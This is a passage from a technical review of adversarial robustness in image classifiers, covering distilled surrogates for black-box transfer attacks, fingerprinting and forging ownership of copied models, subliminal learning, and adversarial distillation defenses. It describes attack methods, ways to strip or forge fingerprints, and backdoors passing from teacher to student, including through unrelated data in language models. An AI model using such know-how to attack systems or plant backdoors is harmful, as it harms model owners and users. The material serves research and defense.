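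## Distilled copies as stand-ins for the original network

Ensemble training is meant to keep networks from sharing weaknesses. An attacker who cannot see the target's weights instead wants a surrogate that shares as many of the target's weaknesses as possible. The attacker can train a student to imitate the target, but the student may not share those weaknesses even if the two networks agree on unaltered images.

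### Students as surrogates

For about a decade, attackers have trained substitute models on a target model's outputs. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used 800 queries to train substitutes for models hosted by Amazon and Google. Adversarial examples made with these substitutes fooled the Amazon model 96.19% of the time and the Google model 88.94%.

In *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022) train a surrogate meant to also work against networks it has never imitated. It learns only from a teacher's probabilities, which is equivalent to setting λ = 0 and T = 1 in the loss of Hinton and colleagues. For a photograph of a papillon, a dog breed, these probabilities also reflect features of other breeds, so the surrogate should learn those features too.

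A CIFAR-10 teacher assigns almost all of its probability to the correct class on its own training images, so its probabilities add little to the correct labels. Yang, Xiao and Yu therefore use CutMix, which pastes a random rectangle from one picture into another. CutMix normally labels the result with a mix of the two classes in proportion to their areas. They replace that label with the teacher's probabilities for the mixed picture.

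In a single-step attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled a DenseNet-121 73.0% of the time. Perturbations from a ResNet-18 student of that network fooled it 74.1% of the time without CutMix and 90.7% with it. With the two architectures swapped, the rates were 45.2%, 46.2% and 72.2%.

They also used a stronger attack on nine ImageNet classifiers, six of which had defences. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 surrogates, averaged over the nine targets.

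| Training of the ResNet-18 surrogate | Success of the surrogate | Success when attacking from the teacher itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 60.4% | no teacher |
| CutMix, labels mixed by area | 52.0% | no teacher |
| CutMix, probabilities from a ResNet-18 | 78.3% | 60.4% |
| CutMix, probabilities from a DenseNet-121 | 71.9% | 60.0% |
| CutMix, probabilities from a MobileNetV2 | 81.6% | 50.9% |

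The second and third rows differ only in their labels, so the improvement comes from the teacher's probabilities. But the student is very unlikely to have improved by copying its teacher's weaknesses. MobileNetV2 is the worst surrogate of the three teachers, yet its student is the best surrogate, 31 points better than MobileNetV2 itself. Yang, Xiao and Yu also do not report how often the student's adversarial examples fool its own teacher. They measure transfer to other networks, which can improve without the student becoming more like its teacher.

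A student can also replace several teachers at once. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) distilled two networks into one student. PGD attacks on the student fooled a third network, GoogLeNet, 95% of the time, compared with 96% for attacks on both teachers together, and the student attacks took a sixth as long. However, the perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 25. If that is on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, it is three times the standard CIFAR-10 limit, and many surrogates might do well with perturbations of that size.

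### Why a little robustness helps

Adversarial training can also improve a surrogate, but only in very small amounts. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50s from a public collection, each trained with a different ℓ2 limit, to create attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The attacks had a budget of 16/255 and counted as successful only if the target gave the attacker's chosen label. ViT is a transformer, and CLIP is a transformer trained to match pictures with captions.

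| ℓ2 limit in the surrogate's training | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

To find out why, they applied feature matching to the surrogate's penultimate layer with the same budget, then measured how similar another network's activations were on the altered image and its target. For VGG-16, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with a limit of 0.1 and 0.33 with a limit of 5. Similarity also rose and then fell for the other networks, but it peaked at a higher limit for transformers.

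Springer and colleagues conclude that a slightly robust network uses features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, while the features of ordinary networks overlap much less with one another. They suspect that very robust networks ignore many of the features that ordinary ones depend on.

"Slightly robust" is relative to the attacker's budget, meaning the size of the change the attacker is allowed to make. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 allows an average change of less than a tenth of one brightness level, while changing every value by 16/255 gives a norm of about 24. Features that withstand the smaller change can easily fail under the larger one. Training with a limit of 0.1 may therefore remove only the most fragile patterns, which are often quirks of a single network, and keep the non-robust features that many networks share. This would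 fit Crawford and colleagues' finding that most successful attacks at very small budgets exploit such quirks.

A rival explanation relies on the smoothness of the surrogate's loss instead of shared features. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) derives a lower bound on the chance of transfer, which rises when the two networks' gradients are more similar and when the surrogate's loss is smoother. A smoother loss gives the attacker gradients that stay valid over a larger region, making the same shared weaknesses easier to find. Springer and colleagues' feature-matching results do not rule this out, because feature matching also follows the surrogate's gradients. Smoothness could also explain the success of distilled surrogates, including the student that outdid MobileNetV2.

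Yang, Xiao and Yu combined the two approaches by distilling a slightly robust ResNet-18. Attacks designed to force a chosen label succeeded 6.9 to 18.1 percentage points more often when crafted on the student than on its teacher, depending on the target, although the student had never trained on an adversarial example. They did not report the same test with an ordinary teacher, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the teacher's robustness.

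### Inherited weaknesses as evidence of copying

If copies inherit weaknesses that independently trained networks lack, a network's owner could use those weaknesses to detect theft. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, looked for such weaknesses. In their scenario, a company sells access to a classifier, and a customer uses its outputs to train a copy. The company can query a suspected copy but cannot see its weights.

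They call an adversarial example conferrable if it produces the same wrong label in the original network and its copies but not in independent networks. Its score for a label t is

$$\mathrm{Confer}(x;t)=\mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{S},x;t)\,\big(1-\mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{R},x;t)\big)$$

where Transfer is the share of networks that give x the label t, 𝒮 is a set of copies and ℛ a set of independent networks. An example that gets label t from 90% of the copies and 40% of the independent networks scores 0.54.

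The owner first trains 18 copies on the original network's answers and 18 independent networks on the correct labels. With S(x) and R(x) as the average outputs of the two groups, and σ as the softmax function, the combined output is E(x) = σ(S(x)(1 − R(x))). The owner then looks for a perturbed image x′ within the budget that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=H\big(1,\max_t E(x')_t\big)-H\big(M(x_0),M(x')\big)+H\big(M(x'),S(x')\big)$$

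Here M is the original network, x₀ the unaltered image and H cross-entropy. The first term favours images on which the copies give some label that the independent networks don't. The second pushes the original network away from its initial prediction, and the third keeps the copies in agreement with the original. Nakkiran's attack also penalised any effect on independent networks, but his perturbations were meant to be specific to one network, whereas these must work on its copies too.

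The resulting images form the network's fingerprint. To test a suspect network, the owner counts how often it gives these images the same wrong labels as the original. On CIFAR-10, with changes to each pixel value limited to 0.025, a suspect counts as a copy if it matches at least 75% of those labels. In a test on new copies and independent networks, the match rate separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. (The AUC is the probability that a random copy scores higher than a random independent network, so guessing gives 0.5.) An earlier fingerprinting method, IPGuard, had an AUC of 0.63.

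IPGuard uses adversarial examples close to the original network's decision boundary. In the same test, 17.61% of them worked on copies and 16.29% on independent networks. The original network's adversarial examples therefore do not necessarily work on a copy, and those near the boundary may be particularly unlikely to. Lukas and colleagues found a clear difference between copies and independent networks only because they used 36 additional networks to search for it.

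Even the examples found by Lukas and colleagues often transfer to independent networks, though less often than to copies. At a limit of 0.01, the match rate averaged 85% in copies and 42% in independent networks. At 0.15, the rates were 98% and 75%. Scores were nearly perfect on the 36 networks used in the search but averaged only 0.49 on new ones at the smaller limit. Lukas and colleagues point out that many of the examples cause a cat to be classified as a dog or a car as a truck, which are mistakes that any network trained on CIFAR-10 is prone to make. The method therefore finds both inherited and common weaknesses.

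A second experiment used 100 classes from ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with 32 by 32 pixel images. It allows a comparison between networks that inherited the original's weights and networks that had only its answers:

| Origin of the tested network | Fingerprint labels matched |
|---|---|
| Original network, fine-tuned in four ways | 82–100% |
| Five architectures trained on the original's answers | 76–99% |
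| Three published methods of extracting a copy | 90–98% |
| The same five architectures trained on correct labels | 34–61% |

For each architecture, the copy matched the labels 36 to 50 percentage points more often than its independent counterpart. Since some copies had a different architecture from the teacher, this extra agreement must have come through the teacher's answers.

### Removing and forging the fingerprint

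Lukas and colleagues tried many ways to remove the fingerprint from CIFAR-10 copies. It survived fine-tuning, retraining with other architectures and published extraction attacks. Pruning, which sets small weights to zero, removed the fingerprint only when it also made the copy too inaccurate to be useful. The fingerprint also survived when half of the copy's training labels were correct labels instead of the teacher's. Copies trained on CINIC, a related dataset that adds ImageNet pictures, matched the fingerprint better than copies trained on CIFAR-10, although they were less accurate.

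Two methods did produce copies without the fingerprint. In the first, the attacker took a network already trained on ImageNet32 and trained it further on CIFAR-10 images, using the original network's outputs as labels. Lukas and colleagues suggest that such a network learns the new task in too few updates to pick up the original's weaknesses. The second method, adversarial training from scratch, was more effective. It reduced the match rate to 15% at a limit of 0.025, well below the rate for independent networks, and the copy was as accurate on clean images as the original.

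An independent test of the conferrable examples was less favourable. Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, gave the owner and the thief separate halves of the training data and used several architectures. The table shows AUC values for the conferrable examples and for the paper's own method, which uses CutMix images instead of adversarial examples.

| Type of copy | Conferrable, CIFAR-10 | CutMix, CIFAR-10 | Conferrable, Tiny-ImageNet | CutMix, Tiny-ImageNet |
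|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original's labels | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained on its probabilities | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained on its labels, then adversarially | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

On CIFAR-10, a few passes of adversarial training made the conferrable examples almost useless and lowered the clean accuracy of the thief's model by 2.5 to 3.8 points. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) still describes adversarial training as a "unique threat" to fingerprints of this kind.

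Guan and colleagues measure how similar a network's outputs are for each pair of CutMix images, then check whether a suspected copy produces the same pattern of similarities. Preparing this test took 4.45 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with about seven hours for conferrable examples. *FBI* (2022) also argues that ordinary images are enough for fingerprinting. Copies inherit some adversarial weaknesses, but they also inherit other behaviour that is easier to measure and harder for a thief to remove.

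A dishonest owner can also forge a fingerprint. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) leave out the part of the search that penalises transfer to independent networks. This produces ordinary transferable adversarial examples, which independent networks will also match. The method works even if the owner has to register the fingerprint before the accused network exists. Liu and colleagues made successful false claims under every scheme they tested, including a claim against Amazon's image recognition service. A match shows that two networks share a weakness, which can happen simply because they learned from similar data.

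### Subliminal learning

Lukas and colleagues trained their copies on a teacher's answers about the task itself. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Their main experiments used language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats continued sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats as well.

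They also had a version for image classifiers, which Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated 100 times. The network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits of MNIST and three extra ones that have no meaning. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the teacher to recognise digits, using only the first ten outputs. The three extra outputs change too, because they depend on the same hidden layers.
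2. Give the student the random weights that the teacher had before training.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise.

The student was trained without digit images, labels or any of the teacher's ten digit outputs. It still classified 55.28% of the MNIST test images correctly on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%.

The shared starting weights make this possible. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights a small distance Δθ_T from the starting point, and let J contain the derivatives of the extra outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's extra outputs have then changed by about JΔθ_T. A student that starts from the same point and takes one gradient step of size η to match them moves by

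$$\Delta\theta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta\theta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta_S\cdot\Delta\theta_T=\eta\,\|J\Delta\theta_T\|^2\ge 0$$

The student's step can therefore never point away from the teacher's, whatever images the student is trained on. If the teacher took one small step towards better digit recognition, the student's step will not make its digit recognition worse, and will usually improve it.

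This argument is not a guarantee, because real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora found that the gradient for matching the extra outputs and the gradient for recognising digits pointed in slightly similar directions at 78% of the steps. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When they removed the shared component from each step, accuracy fell to 10.14%, about the level of guessing. That fall is partly expected, since they removed exactly the part of each step that would improve digit recognition. The student still matched the extra outputs just as well, which is more informative because it means the student could have matched them without learning digits.

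Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, varied the conditions:

| Student | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Same starting weights, only hidden layers trained | 73.11% |
| Same starting weights, only the weights of the extra outputs trained | 8.37% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |

Adding extra outputs helped until there were between five and ten, and random noise worked better than real MNIST images. The proposed explanation is that noise activates more of the hidden layers' possible directions. For transfer between language models, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that teacher and student need the same internal structures to produce and interpret the signal.

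The last row of the table is less conclusive than it looks. Matching the extra outputs does not train the weights that connect the hidden layers to the ten digit outputs, so these weights keep their random starting values. They suit the features that the student has copied if it began with the teacher's starting values, but otherwise they would assign digits more or less at random, even if the hidden layers had learned to distinguish them. A fairer test would train a new last layer on the student's activations and check whether it recognises digits better than one trained on an untrained network's activations.

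Like these signals, non-robust features can carry class information that people don't notice. But non-robust features don't depend on shared starting weights, since other architectures could learn from the perturbations of Ilyas and colleagues. Wallace's clothing experiment didn't need shared starting weights either, because its labels, unlike the three extra outputs, have a fixed meaning in every network.

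A teacher can therefore pass on information in two ways. A student with any architecture can learn from labels and probabilities, and the weaknesses that Lukas and colleagues detected in other architectures must have been passed on this way. A student trained on arbitrary internal signals has learned much about digits only when it started from the teacher's initial weights. Such a student might also inherit weaknesses peculiar to its teacher, like the ones Nakkiran found, but the MNIST experiments measured only accuracy on digits and included no attacks on the student.

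### Direct measurements on students

The clearest recent measurements are of deliberately planted weaknesses. A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, such as a pattern that makes a classifier output the attacker's chosen label. In *BackWeak* (2025), the trigger worked on 18.51% of the student's inputs when the teacher's outputs had a weight of 0.1 in the student's loss, and on 99.49% when the weight was 0.9. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found the same tendency in text. When a teacher had learned to write "tha" instead of "the", its students made this mistake more often as the weight on the teacher's outputs rose.

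*Beyond Owls* (2026) showed that in subliminal learning a backdoor can pass even through unrelated data, though the effect depended heavily on the exact setup. Imitation can therefore transmit a specific fault. But planted faults are a favourable case for transfer, because an attacker can design a trigger to survive distillation, and nobody selects a network's natural weaknesses for that purpose.

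*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) comes closer to measuring natural weaknesses. It trained ResNet-18 students on adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 images, with a teacher's outputs as a guide, and recorded the share of adversarial examples made on the student that also fooled the teacher. This share varied between teachers, and students that had more weaknesses in common with their teacher were more robust. This may be because a very robust teacher that isn't fooled by the student's adversarial examples is harder to learn from than one that is fooled by them.

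## Adversarial training guided by an ordinary or a robust teacher

A student that can inherit its teacher's weaknesses might also inherit its strengths. Several defences use a teacher to guide a network's training on adversarial examples. An ordinary teacher is meant to supply the useful, non-robust features that adversarial training discards, and a robust teacher is meant to supply robust ones. Either kind is worthwhile only if it does better than adversarial training without a teacher. The earliest defence based on distillation used no adversarial examples, and it failed.

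### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a teacher with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Record the teacher's probabilities for every training image at the same temperature.
3. Train a student with the same architecture to match these probabilities, again at temperature T.
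4. Set the temperature back to 1 when the student classifies new images.

At temperature T, the derivative of each output probability with respect to a pixel contains a factor of 1/T, so a high temperature makes the network less sensitive to its input. Papernot and colleagues expected the student's weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but noted that this needed further formal analysis.

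In the first tests, distillation appeared to be an excellent defense against an attack that changes up to 112 input values by a large amount. With T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The average size of the gradients was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images before distillation.

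Those tiny gradients were the only thing protecting the network. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out that a student trained with its logits divided by 100 learns logits about 100 times as large. In their replication, the average size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. Suppose the correct class's logit is 10 higher than another class's in an ordinary network and 1,000 higher in the distilled one. At temperature 1, the distilled network gives the other class a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient rounds to zero too, so an attack that follows it cannot start. But multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the same perturbations still cause errors.

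Carlini and Wagner's own attack, which works with the logits directly, succeeded on every image they tried, on both datasets and with three ways of measuring the perturbation. To produce a chosen wrong label on CIFAR-10, the attack had to change pixel values by up to 0.023 on average, compared with 0.013 for an ordinary network. Both are below the usual limit of 8/255. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the single-step gradient attack still failed after they divided the logits by T to restore the gradients.

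Both networks in this procedure were trained only on unaltered images, so nothing pushed the student to drop its non-robust features. The later methods add that pressure by combining distillation with adversarial training.

### Aligning the student with an accurate teacher

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Vanilla Feature Distillation for Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off in Adversarial Training*, start from the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that non-robust features are useful. They train an ordinary network on clean images, freeze its weights, and use it as the teacher for a student with the same architecture. The student minimises

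$$\mathcal{L}=L(x,y)+\beta\,L_{adv}(x',y)+\lambda\Big(\|s(x')-t(x)\|_2+\|s(x)-t(x)\|_2\Big)$$

Here x is a clean image with label y, and x′ is an adversarial version made against the student. L is the ordinary loss, and L_adv is the loss of whichever kind of adversarial training the method extends. The functions s and t give the student's and the teacher's activations in the same layer. The teacher receives only the clean image, and the student is trained to match the resulting teacher activations on both x and x′. Of the layers Cao and colleagues tried in a ResNet-18, the end of the last block worked best.

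They added the method to four kinds of adversarial training, TRADES, MART, ALP and HAT. ALP pairs a network's logits on clean and attacked images, and HAT already uses an ordinary network as a helper. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with PGD at 8/255 for 20 steps.

| Training | Clean, without teacher | Clean, with teacher | PGD, without | PGD, with | Carlini–Wagner, without | Carlini–Wagner, with |
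|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALP | 83.7% | 88.3% | 51.8% | 52.6% | 29.7% | 33.1% |
| TRADES | 81.1% | 87.5% | 53.5% | 54.7% | 53.2% | 55.5% |
| MART | 82.3% | 88.7% | 55.4% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| HAT | 83.9% | 88.3% | 49.8% | 52.2% | 44.9% | 46.5% |

Clean accuracy rose by 4.4 to 6.4 points and robust accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 5.5 to 11.8 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.3 to 4.7. The choice of what to match seems to matter, since LBGAT, an earlier method that transfers an ordinary network's logits, raised the clean accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 to only 83.1%.

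The gain in clean accuracy is convincing, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Cao and colleagues report that TRADES gained 4.3 points of robust accuracy on average. This average combines gains of 5.9 to 6.7 points on three transfer attacks with an average gain of 2.2 points on three white-box attacks. The transfer results mostly follow clean accuracy, because perturbations from a separate network seldom fool these students. Cao and colleagues also did not use AutoAttack. The gains of the activation module A3 had shrunk under AutoAttack, so a gain of one or two points under PGD could easily disappear.

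### How a non-robust teacher can guide a robust student

Cao and colleagues attribute their results to the student preserving non-robust features, which seems a strange defense because an attacker can exploit them. But an attacker can reverse a non-robust feature within the perturbation budget, so the student cannot recover the feature's original value from an attacked image. To make s(x′) resemble t(x), the student has to reproduce the teacher's activation from information that survives the attack.

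The toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable number and 400 weak clues, illustrates this. Suppose the teacher's activation is the average of the weak clues. This average is about 0.2 times the label on clean inputs, but an attacker can reverse its sign. A student that copied the average would match the teacher perfectly on clean inputs and get the sign wrong on attacked ones. Among linear students that give all 400 clues the same weight, the one that minimises the sum of the two expected squared distances gives the clues zero weight and multiplies the reliable number by 0.19, so it imitates a non-robust activation by using a robust feature.

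This explains why an ordinary teacher need not make the student fragile, but not why clean accuracy rises. The toy student is no more accurate than one trained adversarially without a teacher, so something else must help on photographs. The teacher's activations describe each image in more detail than a label does, which could reduce overfitting. Some of the teacher's features may be reversible on some images and safe on others. The student may also keep some truly non-robust features, since doing so reduces the distance on clean images.

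Some evidence suggests that the student keeps non-robust features. Cao and colleagues found that a larger weight λ on the teacher raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness, and they attribute the loss to reliance on these features. DVERGE combined with adversarial training had a similar loss of robustness at the usual budget. But Cao and colleagues' plots of the student's activations show only how well the classes separate, not which features separate them. The fixed-label test of Ilyas and colleagues could help determine whether those features are non-robust. If an ordinary teacher had passed on non-robust features, a new network should learn more about the correct classes from perturbations made on the teacher's student than from perturbations made on a network with plain adversarial training.

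### An ordinary and a robust teacher together

*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of teacher. It extends Information Bottleneck Distillation, a 2023 method with only a robust teacher. The 2023 method applies the same principle as the channel-splitting method of Kim, Lee and Ro, but it doesn't add noise or sort channels. It uses the match between the student's and the teacher's outputs as a proxy for information about the label, and the distance between their activations as a proxy for the penalty on information about the image.

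In July 2026, Takahashi and colleagues added an ordinary teacher for the clean images. Their "joint" version minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,H\big(p_o(x),q(x)\big)+\alpha\,H\big(p_r(x'),q(x')\big)+\beta\big[(1-\alpha)\,D_o(x)+\alpha\,D_r(x')\big]$$

where q is the student's output, p_o and p_r are the outputs of the ordinary and robust teachers, and H is cross-entropy. D_o and D_r are squared distances between the activations of the student and each teacher. Learned weights determine how much each pair of layers counts. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.8, the robust teacher has nine times the weight of the ordinary one.

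For a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, the ordinary teacher had little effect on accuracy. With one way of regularising the weights, it raised clean accuracy from 83.25% to 84.02% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.81% to 51.89%. In a second setup, with different regularisation and more attack steps during training, it raised clean accuracy from 83.62% to 84.38% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.78% to 51.39%. Training took about 1.5 times as long.

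Takahashi and colleagues judge the balance between clean and robust accuracy by their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. With AutoAttack, the joint version scored 64.16 and the one-teacher version 63.96, each in its better setup. In their appendix, however, the one-teacher version scored 64.19 with α = 0.85, slightly above the joint version. On CIFAR-100 at the standard settings, the joint version gained 1.2 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.25 points under AutoAttack.

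The joint version had a larger gain and a smaller loss when the student was larger. With one million weights, it gained 0.69 points of clean accuracy over the one-teacher version but lost 0.74 points under AutoAttack. With 21 million, it gained 1.15 and lost 0.16. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that a larger network may have enough capacity to learn from both teachers.

Giving the ordinary teacher more influence reduced robustness more than it improved clean accuracy. Automatic balancing from B-MTARD, an earlier two-teacher method, shifted the training towards clean images. The joint version's clean accuracy rose 2.75 points to 86.77%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack fell 4.75 points to 47.14%.

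### What a robust teacher adds to the loss

Training with a robust teacher on adversarial examples is called adversarial distillation. Its standard loss, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trace to a method named ARD, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ARD}=(1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,q(x)\big)+\alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}(x)\,\|\,q^{(T)}(x')\big)$$

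The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the clean one. Some versions give the teacher the attacked image as well.

Melis and colleagues proved that at T = 1 the second term amounts to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. For a given adversarial example, the gradient with respect to the student's logit for class i is

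$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big)=q_i(x')-p_i(x)$$

Suppose the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 on an attacked picture of a cat. With the correct label, the gradient for the cat logit is −0.5, so training raises that logit. A teacher that gives "cat" 0.99 produces nearly the same gradient, −0.49. A teacher that gives "cat" only 0.4 produces a gradient of +0.1, so training lowers the logit slightly. An uncertain teacher can therefore stop training from pushing the student to fit the image.

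One would expect the most robust teachers to produce the most robust students. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* found otherwise. It trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with four public teachers, listed here under the names of their first authors:

| Teacher | AutoAttack accuracy of the teacher | AutoAttack accuracy of the student | Student's fall from its best PGD accuracy, in points |
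|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 |
| Rebuffi | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 |
| Gowal | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 |
| Chen | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. TRADES without a teacher reached 46.46%, which is higher than the students of the Bartoldson and Gowal teachers reached. The last column measures robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images late in training while it keeps rising on training images. Teacher size doesn't explain the pattern, because Gowal's teacher is the smallest of the four and Rebuffi's is much larger.

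### Images that a small network cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to particular training images. They trained 60 networks of the same architecture, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and took every network at its peak robust test accuracy. They call a training image robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassify it under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255, and learnable if all 60 classify it correctly. The counts for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images depend on the architecture:

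| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

(The paper gives the same two numbers for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error. The trend doesn't depend on it, since WideResNet-28-10 also has far fewer unlearnable images than ResNet-18.)

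Lee and Chung conclude that larger networks can represent robust features that smaller ones cannot. The counts alone don't establish this, because a larger network might have memorised more of the training images by the time its robust accuracy peaked. Whether an image is unlearnable also depends on the budget, just as the robustness of a feature does. ResNet-18 had 38 unlearnable images at 2/255 and 7,865 at 10/255.

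In a more informative test, Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training. It still fitted these images almost perfectly, and its robust accuracy on test images followed the same course as with the correct labels. When they shuffled the labels of equally many learnable images instead, robust test accuracy fell sharply. The correct labels of the unlearnable images therefore did almost nothing to help the ResNet-18 generalize to new images.

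### A student that memorises noise

To explain why such images do harm, Lee and Chung analyse a small network with two layers. Each input consists of several patches. One patch contains a signal, which is the label (+1 or −1) times a fixed direction. In learnable images this direction is u, and in unlearnable ones it is v. The other patches contain only random noise. The student's output is a sum of cubes over its filters w_r and the patches x_p:

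$$f(X)=\sum_r\sum_p\langle w_r,x_p\rangle^3$$

Lee and Chung keep every filter in the student at a right angle to v, so the student cannot detect the signal in an unlearnable image. Both u and v are robust features, since the attack is too weak to erase them. In the model, the two teachers differ only in how they respond to v. On an unlearnable image, the "good" teacher cannot detect v either and gives each label a probability of one half, while the "bad" teacher detects v and gives the correct label a probability close to one.

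Let m be the student's output on the attacked image times the correct label, and let p be the probability that the teacher gives to this label. The gradient of the distillation loss is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial m}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}-p$$

Early in training, the student favours neither class on an unlearnable image, so m is close to 0 and the first term is about one half. With the good teacher, p is also one half and the gradient vanishes. With the bad teacher, the gradient is about −0.5 and stays large until the student fits the label. Because the student cannot detect the signal, it can fit the label only by memorising the noise in the other patches.

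An attacker can exploit the memorised noise on new images, because small changes to a patch's many dimensions add up. Lee and Chung proved that the student learns u with either teacher. Its robust error on new learnable images approaches zero with the good teacher, for at least as long as a student with the bad teacher needs to memorise the noise. The error is at least about one half with the bad teacher. Adversarial training on the correct labels fails in the same way, and a few unlearnable images are enough to cause this failure.

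The proof's conditions are far from practice. The number of dimensions must grow roughly with the square of the number of images, which would mean billions of dimensions for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. The proof also assumes that the attacker may change only the signal patch during training. Lee and Chung consider this setting idealised and failure in it especially significant. But the restriction also means that training never penalises the student for relying on fragile noise, whereas real adversarial training would.

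Experiments on real images still support the main prediction. Lee and Chung started with a training set of learnable CIFAR-10 images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images grew for both ordinary adversarial training and distillation from Gowal's teacher. A student distilled from Chen's teacher kept a stable test accuracy even at 20%. It never fitted all its training images, which suggests that it did not fit the unlearnable ones.

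Nakkiran had seen something similar without a teacher, when a ResNet-18 that had to fit wrong labels became vulnerable to tiny changes to its input. So a bad teacher may create bugs in the student in place of the robust feature that the student can't represent. Nobody has tested whether attacks on these students exploit quirks of one network or features that other networks share.

### Choosing a teacher by its uncertainty

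Lee and Chung turn the theory into a rule for choosing teachers. They find a rough set of unlearnable images with a single adversarially trained network, attack those images, and measure the teacher's average entropy on them:

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c$$

With ten classes, entropy runs from 0 for complete certainty to 2.30 for an even guess. Chen's teacher scored 1.91, Rebuffi's 1.58, Bartoldson's 0.87 and Gowal's 0.20, and their students' robustness followed the same order. Across 19 public teachers, the correlation between entropy and the student's robust accuracy was above 0.9. A teacher's own robust accuracy did not help in choosing one.

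The choice of teacher also mattered more than the choice of method. Lee and Chung compared a large Gowal model (entropy 0.06) with a larger version of Chen's (1.88) as teachers, using five published distillation methods. With every method, the students of Chen's model did better under AutoAttack, by 8.2 to 11.6 points. With the same teacher, the methods differed by at most 5.5 points.

Overfitting accounts for only part of this difference. At the end of training, Chen's students averaged 12.5 points higher accuracy under PGD than Gowal's. Early stopping, a much simpler remedy, would have roughly halved the gap, to 5.8 points, if every student had stopped at its best robust test accuracy.

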